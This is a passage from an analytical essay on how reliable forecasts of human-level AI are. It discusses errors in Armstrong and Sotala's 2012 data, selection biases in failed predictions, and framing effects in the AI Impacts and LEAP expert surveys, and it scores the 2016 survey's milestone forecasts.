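The comparison of experts with non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was based on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). She traced the mistake to a column headed "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how each predictor had reached a date. It marked 62 predictions, the same number that the paper had attributed to experts. The label seems to have covered both experts who gave a date from intuition and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. An AI researcher who argued from a model would therefore have been counted as a non-expert.

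Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were listed as both experts and non-experts. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was listed as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title as Grace's, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and said it came from a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data. He added that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

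The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts predict alike, but it doesn't show that experts predict better. Grace didn't have time to classify all 95 predictions by actual expertise and repeat the analysis. Armstrong did a rough version instead, comparing four groups of predictors.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
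| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do look different. AGI researchers' predictions are closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. This could mean that AGI researchers know something other AI researchers don't, or that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Every group except "others" still favors dates 10 to 25 years away.

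Ten years after the correction, Sarma and colleagues still quote the original finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They use it to argue that nobody can measure how well calibrated AGI forecasts are. The quotation no longer supports that argument, but the argument still holds because it rests mainly on the fact that AGI has not arrived.

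### Predicting AI just in time

A second popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, Armstrong and Sotala compared it with the predicted date for AI. Only 12 predictions (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. Those 12 may include people who expected to die shortly before AI arrived, contrary to the law. If the 55 gaps had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about nine would have fallen in the same ten-year window. Twelve is not much more than nine, so the result gives the law little support.

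The Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, implies that a 30-year-old should expect a much longer wait than a 60-year-old. If predictors tend to say "twenty years" instead, their age makes no difference. The two theories give the same prediction for people with about twenty years left to live, so a few well-known predictors in their sixties can make the law look true. A looser version, that most predictors expect to live to see AI, may well be correct. But it is poor evidence of wishful thinking, because anyone under sixty who expects AI in twenty years also expects to see it.

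### Why every failure is too early

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed, most of them from before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala found that these 15 had much the same distribution of predicted waiting times as the rest, and suspected that newer predictions shared their errors. Others use such failures to argue that people always predict AI too early.

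All the failed predictions were too early, because nobody can show that a prediction was too late until human-level AI arrives. Suppose ten forecasters gave median dates of 1985, 1993, 2000, 2012, 2020, 2040, 2050, 2060, 2075 and 2100. The first five dates have passed without human-level AI, but nobody can yet show that any of the ten was too late.

| When someone checks | Too early | Too late | Still open |
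|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, with no AGI | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After AGI arrives in 2030 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After AGI arrives in 2090 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

At the end of 2026, a critic can list five failed predictions and no successes. If AGI arrives in 2030, half of the group's dates were too early and half too late, so the group had no bias. If it arrives in 2090, the group was far too optimistic. The critic's list is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the group was biased. With twenty forecasters and the same spread of dates, the list would have ten failures and still couldn't show this.

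The share of predictions that have failed is more informative than the number. If eight of ten predicted dates had passed without AGI, most of the group would have been too early, whenever AGI arrived. In the real data, only 15 of 95 predictions (16%) had failed, but many were recent and had not had time to fail. A fairer test would take every prediction made before, say, 1980 and count how many of the dates have passed. If most have, those forecasters were too optimistic as a group. This test would need a complete record, which published predictions probably don't provide, because someone who expects AI in five hundred years has little reason to write an article about it.

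The same effect weakens the comparison between failed predictions and the rest. A prediction made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if it expected human-level AI within 32 years, so a list of failures leaves out predictions that looked further ahead. Short-range forecasts about AI avoid the problem because they come due whether or not the event happens.

### Long-range forecasts that came due

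For other technologies, researchers can check every old forecast whose date has passed. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did this for both short-range and long-range forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extended the work to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects including population and the economy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked descriptions of warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. In 2002, Richard Albright scored the technology forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

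| Evaluation | Sample | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | The event happens within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts, 128 of them about technology | The same rule, or the forecaster's own range | 36% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology | The technology exists somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
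| Albright, in Muehlhauser | 100 technology forecasts | Eight judges' average rating is "okay" or better | About 45% |

Most of the difference between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring rules. If someone in 2026 forecast AGI for 2050 and it arrived in 2030, the forecast would fail under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, which gives a 24-year forecast a margin of about seven years each way, or 2043 to 2057. Kott and Perconti would count it as a success, because the technology existed by the stated year. Their rule measures whether forecasters correctly predicted what people would build, and it doesn't penalise dates that were much too late.

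Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory, had ten senior Army scientists judge the forecasts, with at least four judging each statement. When a source had written that something was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti reworded it as an unqualified prediction, which could make the forecasters look either better or worse than they were. They also did not count important technologies that all five sources had missed, which they call a more serious limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts.

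Mullins's study and the one by Fye and colleagues judged forecasts by almost the same rule but got very different results for long horizons. In the 2018 study, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded slightly more often (37%) than ten-year forecasts (34%). One reason may be that the allowed error grows with the horizon, so a ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. The samples also differed, since the 2018 study used 16 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen partly for their careful analysis.

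Forecasts from expert judgement succeeded 17% of the time, while a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. Mullins still concludes that every forecasting method beat guessing. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and when it failed to show this, Mullins took the method to be better. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49% of the time. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by RAND, so the gap may reflect that study more than expert judgement in general.

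In both studies, events were as likely to come before the forecast date as after it. This finding also has a selection effect, which makes it less reassuring about AGI dates. Mullins could measure the error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. The other 187 include events that may still happen, and every forecast of those was too early. Leaving them out makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were. A list of failed AGI forecasts has the opposite bias, because it leaves out every forecast that may prove too late.

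### Computers, confidence and missing baselines

Several of these evaluations found that forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others, which is directly relevant to AI. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, against 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications as correct and fewer than half of the others. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why from their data.

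Albright's explanation was that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the best-rated forecasts in the book, required more of something that already existed. The worst-rated included human hibernation, which nobody knew how to achieve. If Albright is right, forecast dates for AGI deserve more trust to the extent that AGI lies on such a trend. Lifland and Erdil disagree about how far it does, and the old forecasts can't settle the question.

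In their 1967 book, Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely by 2000. The wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90–95% of the forecasts to come true, about twice the share that did. If he is right, they were more overconfident than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from the historical record, for several reasons. Most old forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Vague wording is another problem. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Today's arguments over the definition of AGI raise the same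 problem. There is also usually no baseline, such as a poll from the time or a simple extrapolation, for judging whether the successes were hard to foresee. For example, a 76% success rate in forecasting weapons would be unimpressive if informed readers in the 1990s had expected most of those weapons anyway.

Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy's notes on the study list forecasts that its scoring rule handled oddly. One, from 1975, was that a certain set of deep-space antennas would exist in 1985. They were already in place by 1972, so the study recorded the forecast as thirteen years off, even though the antennas did exist in 1985.

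The best-designed evidence that Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about politics and economics and had them state probabilities. In results published in 2005, the experts' probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and about 16 points for longer ones. Their forecasts explained roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at long range. Accuracy fell only slightly with distance, but the longer forecasts mostly covered three to five years, while a forecast made in 2026 for AGI in 2050 covers 24 years.

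## Expert surveys and the effect of how the question is asked

The record of old predictions leaves out everyone who never wrote one down. A survey can reach some of those people, because researchers choose a group in advance, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, and ask all its members the same question. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues counted 19 surveys about the arrival of human-level AI, the first from 1972.

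### The main surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–13 poll of four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. The poll asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because existing labels such as "AGI" would have linked the questionnaire to particular camps.

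AI Impacts kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports its first survey, which went in 2016 to every author at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) covers a second round with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in 2025, describes the third and largest round, which surveyed authors from six publication venues in October 2023. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019 with a less demanding definition.

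The most recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. It includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for comparison (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute chose the experts for their standing and regularly sends them new questions.

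| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Event | Even-odds year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 conference authors | 20% | Machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
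| 2022 | 738 conference authors | 17% | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| 2026 | LEAP's experts | chosen panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059, and small corrections to the data later changed it by a year. The 2019 survey drew 524 replies, of which 296 contained usable forecasts.

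The dates in the last column are for different events, so they can't be read as a single trend. Answers also depend heavily on the question and on who is asked. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people gave their view on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Six years later, only 7 of the 170 people in the poll by Müller and Bostrom ticked "never" when asked for the even-odds year of HLMI. This does not necessarily mean that AI researchers had become more optimistic, because the later poll used a less demanding question and had different respondents.

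### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gave only three points on a probability curve. Half of them, chosen at random, saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and estimated the chance of arrival within each.

The analysts then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They averaged everyone's probabilities for each year to get a single curve for the whole group, and found the year in which it reached 50%. The 2023 curve, which combined 1,714 people's answers, passed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

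Averaging respondents' forecasts combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Suppose that half of the respondents are certain HLMI will arrive by 2035 and the other half are certain it will not arrive before 2100. The averaged curve stays at 50% from 2035 to 2100, although no respondent thinks the chance is near 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a similar split on a question about automating every job. The probabilities that people's curves gave for 2080 and 2100 formed one cluster near zero and another near 100%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the LEAP data to individual experts' uncertainty and about half to disagreement between them.

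Respondents seem not to realise how much they disagree. In 2016 more than half of them guessed that they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher on the date of HLMI, and 44% gave the same answer in 2023. The published charts may also lead readers to underestimate the disagreement. The narrow band around the group curve measures how precisely the survey estimates the average. It became narrower in 2023 because more people answered, not because their forecasts had converged.

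Adamczewski also tested the step that fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that fit all three points exactly, the group result barely changed.

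The choice between a mean and a median matters much more. If five respondents put the chance that machines can do every job by 2080 at 0%, 1%, 5%, 90% and 100%, the mean is about 39% and the median is 5%. A few confident respondents pull the mean up for early dates, and a few doubters hold it down for late ones. In the 2023 data on automating every job, doubters kept the mean below 80% until the year 2843. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is the better choice. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of each of the two gamma parameters, which moved the year when the 2016 survey's forecast reaches 50% from 2061 to 2058. The middle of the curve is therefore fairly robust to the choice of method, but the early and late parts are not.

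### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asked each half of its sample the same question in a different form. In the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked for a year put the even-odds date 40 years away, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave 30%. If the answers had been consistent, the second figure would have been 50%. Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers shows the same gap. The figures below are plain medians of the responses, with no curve fitting.

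| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 30% | 50% |
| Years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 90 | 70 |
| Chance of full automation of labor within 20 years | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance of full automation of labor within 50 years | 3% | 10% |

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked for a probability did not reach 50% until the 40-year mark. After curve fitting, the estimates were 17 and 34 years, respectively. Asking for a probability also produced later forecasts for occupations. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues estimated that asking for years shortened forecasts by 57%.

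One 2023 result shows the size of the effect at a shorter range. A randomly chosen half of the sample was asked how likely it was that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, and the typical answer was 50%. The other half was asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% named a year before 2043.

Psychologists who study forecasting already knew about this difference, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate answers. They gave the two halves equal weight, and AI Impacts has done so ever since. The published median of 2047 therefore combines the answers of a group whose even-odds year was 2040 and a group whose even-odds year was 2057. It would have been different if the researchers had used only one form, as Müller and Bostrom did when they asked everyone for years.

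### Asking about tasks or about jobs

A second experiment, in which some respondents forecast the "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI, produced a much larger gap. AI Impacts defined full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the even-odds year for full automation was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

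The order of the two dates makes little sense. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. The 2016 answers also conflict over a single job. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher within 50 years, even though HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does.

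Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the 69-year gap, but they suggest several explanations. The first is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who expect a war or a collapse might therefore give later dates for full automation. But this could explain such a large gap only if most respondents thought a very long interruption was likely.

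Another possibility is that the earlier questions drew respondents' attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. The 2016 medians fit this explanation. Respondents gave even odds that their chosen occupation would be automated within 100 years and that full automation would arrive within 90 years, so they may have based the second answer on the first. If so, going through the details made the forecasts later, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy's effect.

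Respondents may also have read the words differently. A "task" can suggest desk work, whereas an "occupation" such as surgery plainly involves physical work. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace their workers, although the survey told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". That mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they write that the full-automation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Large language models drafted most of their report, though the researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Respondents spent a median of about 16 minutes on the whole survey, so they had less time to notice the instruction.

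The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right, because the two sets of questions differ in several ways. A better test would change one feature at a time, for example by giving the no-disruption instruction to both groups or asking about full automation without the list of jobs.

In 2016, AI Impacts tried a third approach, similar to a base rate. It asked people how long they had worked in their part of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the field had covered in that time. An answer of 10 years and 20% implied another 40 years at the same pace. Robin Hanson, who devised the method, had found that it gave much later dates than asking for one directly.

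Readers mostly see just one of these answers. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the earlier HLMI date, and one gave both. He therefore pooled the answers to both questions. In the pooled result, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations. The middle half of the experts put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The pooled 50% date, 2073, doesn't match the answers to either question, but pooling keeps writers from quoting whichever answer suits their argument.

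### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

The even-odds year for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The drop reflects a real change in the typical AI researcher's opinion, or at least in her answer, rather than sampling noise or a change of sample. Among people who gave years, Grace and colleagues found that the average had moved about 12.5 years earlier, with a margin of error from 7.6 to 17.4 years. In 2023 they also invited people who had published at four more venues, but those from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else. The wording of the HLMI question was the same.

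Surprising news, such as the release of GPT-4, should change a good forecaster's answer, and a group that still answered 2060 afterward would be harder to trust. But the forecasts changed mainly on questions about the distant future. Respondents in both years also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. These dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved from 2029 to 2027, which was still later than the 2025 given in the 2016 survey. Among the occupations, the date for truck drivers did not change, while the date for AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier.

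This pattern may mean that respondents learned the right lesson. ChatGPT was surprising because one system could do so many things, which is more relevant to a question about all tasks than to one about laundry. The pattern may also mean that people hold their views about distant events loosely, so a year of exciting headlines can move their answers a long way. The wording experiments favour the second explanation to some extent, because people with firm views about 2050 would not give such different answers to two forms of one question. Both explanations could be true, with respondents learning something real but expressing it in numbers they had never thought through.

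Surveying the same people again would help, because a change in the answers could not then come from a change in the sample. Zhang and colleagues re-contacted the 2016 respondents three years later and could match 49 of them. The year by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving had moved from 2062 to 2076, while for separate samples of researchers it had moved only from 2058 to 2060. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, and it also shows how far a small group's median can drift.

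LEAP asks the same people repeatedly. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised their rating by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

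In the 2023 survey, the 17-year gap between the two forms of the HLMI question was larger than the 13-year change since 2022. The 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and for jobs was about four times as large as the gap between the two forms. Any single date from such a survey is therefore uncertain by decades, even if the experts are right. The change between two surveys is more trustworthy than either date, because the wording was the same both times and its effect should largely cancel out. The shift toward earlier dates also holds for the half of the 2023 sample that gave the later dates. That half put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2057, still slightly earlier than the 2060 that both halves together gave in 2022.

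### The condition behind LEAP's 2050

LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on more than half of its panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. In the April and May 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked panelists for the probability that this would happen, then for the year in which they expected it to happen, assuming that it does. To count as AGI, a system must beat a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

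The median expert gave an 80% probability to the first question. For the second, the medians were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years.

| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

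The overall chance is only 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in about 2057 if probability builds up evenly between those years. This figure is also rough because it combines medians of separate answers. The expert in the middle on the first question may not be in the middle on the second, so an exact figure would need each panelist's own pair of answers. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which makes their overall chance 40% by that year.

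The wording adds a further delay. A panelist who expects AGI to exist in 2045 might also expect several years of argument before most of her colleagues agree that it does, so she should give the later year. Questions about what a panel will say are also easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how LEAP's own summary misdescribed one and had to be reworded. In the institute's post on the 2026 wave, a footnote describes the AGI question as about beating top human performance, a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the main text.

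The three series also differ in how they treat people who think the event may never happen. LEAP's first question lets them give a low probability for the whole century. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box and left those answers out of their averages, although 28 of the 170 respondents ticked it for the 90% date. AI Impacts replaced "never" with 100 million years and fitted a gamma curve, which always reaches 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues warn that this assumption can distort the later part of the curve. LEAP's AGI excludes physical work, so one would expect it to arrive before HLMI, yet LEAP's date of 2057 is ten years later than the 2047 of the AI Impacts survey. Differences in how the researchers asked the question and counted the answers may explain much of that gap.

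### Who answers

The poll by Müller and Bostrom is the clearest case of the choice of sample affecting the result. They had organised the philosophy conference and one of the AGI conferences, and had hosted the other, so many of those invited knew who was asking. People from the AGI conferences had the highest response rate, at 65%, against 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% among the Greek researchers, and they supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Their median year was 2040, the same as for the whole sample, while the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts in AI and that people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early. Müller and Bostrom published the figures for each group, so others can see the problem.

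AI Impacts took more care to limit response bias. Its invitations described the topic vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, and in 2023 it offered $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. The researchers also compared samples of people who had and had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Most such traits had little connection with forecasts.

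Forecasts did differ, however, by where respondents studied. In 2016, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. A survey's median therefore depends on the mix of countries in its sample, and nobody knows which mix would give the most accurate forecast. Comparing the citations and employers of respondents and non-respondents also cannot show whether the 85% who did not reply in 2023 hold different views about AI.

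Incentives are weak in all of these surveys. A $50 payment rewards people for finishing the questionnaire, not for being right, and anonymous respondents have no reputation to lose. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) required more effort from its experts and superforecasters, who forecast long-range risks and debated them. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they may have spent more time on their forecasts than people in earlier surveys, and they had incentives to be accurate. However, organisers cannot pay people for the accuracy of a 2050 forecast until 2050.

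The same analysis gives reasons for and against trusting superforecasters more than AI researchers. Superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but they built their track record mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. Superforecasters and experts disagreed on most questions in the XPT, but their AGI dates in LEAP's 2026 wave were only three years apart, so choosing one group over the other makes little difference to that forecast.

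Experts' professions seem to affect their forecasts less than people assume. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5% expected by chance. These results don't support the common view that economists are sceptical and engineers excited. But only 20 of the panel's industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, too few to conclude much about the people who build the most capable systems.

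Leaders of AI companies have given much earlier dates than the LEAP panel. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In the same month Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second presidential term, which ends in January 2029. LEAP's median expert gave 2050 for AGI as the panel defines it.

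The gap doesn't show whose forecasts are more accurate. Company leaders may see results before outsiders do, which would be a reason to give their forecasts more weight. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to build AI companies, and leaders may gain financially if investors and customers believe their forecasts. Armstrong's comparison of old predictions raised a similar difficulty about AGI researchers. Asking a company's staff for their forecasts when they are hired and again a few years later would help separate what they learn there from the views they already held.

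## How forecasts about AI have scored once they could be checked

Nobody can yet score the arrival dates that AI researchers gave in these surveys, but their forecasts for the 32 narrower milestones have begun to come due. Grace and colleagues noted that these forecasts would eventually show how reliable the experts were. They had some reason for optimism, since progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and the average of many people's forecasts usually beats that of one person picked at random. But they cited Tetlock's long study of political experts, who did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

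### Thirty-two milestones

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's milestones six and a half years later. One group of respondents had given dates by which they thought each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore could see only what labs had made public, so he checked whether anyone was known to have done each task by February 2023. He compared the results with the median respondents' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, which left a lab one year to do the work.

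He used only the three probabilities that respondents had seen. For example, the median dates gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he counted the forecast for five and a half years as 10%. He also used 10% for tasks that had not yet reached their 10% date. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and the experts had expected about 9.

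| Forecast as counted | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore first published 0.19, but two days later he changed his verdicts on two tasks: beating the best players at the video game StarCraft 2 and explaining a computer's moves in a game. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because the experts had given that task 50%, which adds 0.25 to the total whether or not the event happens. The score rose because he decided that AI could explain its moves, which the experts had given only 10%.

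Another close call was whether AI could write a history essay good enough for high marks at school. Levermore had a teacher grade ChatGPT's essay on the whaling industry, and she gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. If he had counted the task as achieved, the experts' score would have risen to 0.24, just below the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

An even better comparison is with a forecaster who knew that AI would achieve 31% of the tasks, but not which ones, and so gave every task a 31% chance. She would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.215. The experts did no better, with almost the same score, but matching her is a respectable result because nobody in 2016 knew that share. Levermore's rounding does not explain the experts' score, since estimating each task's chance from a straight line between its median dates gives 0.22.

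Levermore also tested whether the experts had the overall pace right. He calculated that they would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Applying his rounding rule to the published medians instead gives 0.24 and 0.25, which are still worse than the experts' actual 0.21. He took the worse scores as a slight reason to trust the experts' unresolved forecasts and to doubt much earlier or later estimates.

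### Text and code against games and robots

The totals of 9 expected and 10 achieved are close because two large errors in opposite directions roughly cancel out. Levermore noticed that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The table below sorts his 32 verdicts by type of task, with expected numbers from the same straight-line estimates.

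| Type of task | Tasks | Expected by the experts | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, writing and coding | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Games and robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Speech, translation, images, music, mathematics and physics | 14 | 2.8 | 3 |

The experts underestimated progress in text and code by almost a factor of three and overestimated it in games and robotics by a factor of four. Poker was the only success in games and robotics. The groups are small, and sorting tasks after seeing the outcomes can always produce a pattern, but these gaps are large enough to take seriously.

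Some of the shortfall in games may be due to labs' lack of interest. The survey question was about what a leading lab could do if it tried, while Levermore counted only what someone had publicly done. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best humans at Angry Birds within six years, but few labs have much reason to build a system for that.

The blogger Scott Alexander also graded the 2016 forecasts. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), he found that the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and at first he called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He then looked at the 2022 survey, in which a mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions. Nine milestones had been reached by the time he wrote, all earlier than the 2022 group's median dates. For eight of the nine, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of its happening so soon.

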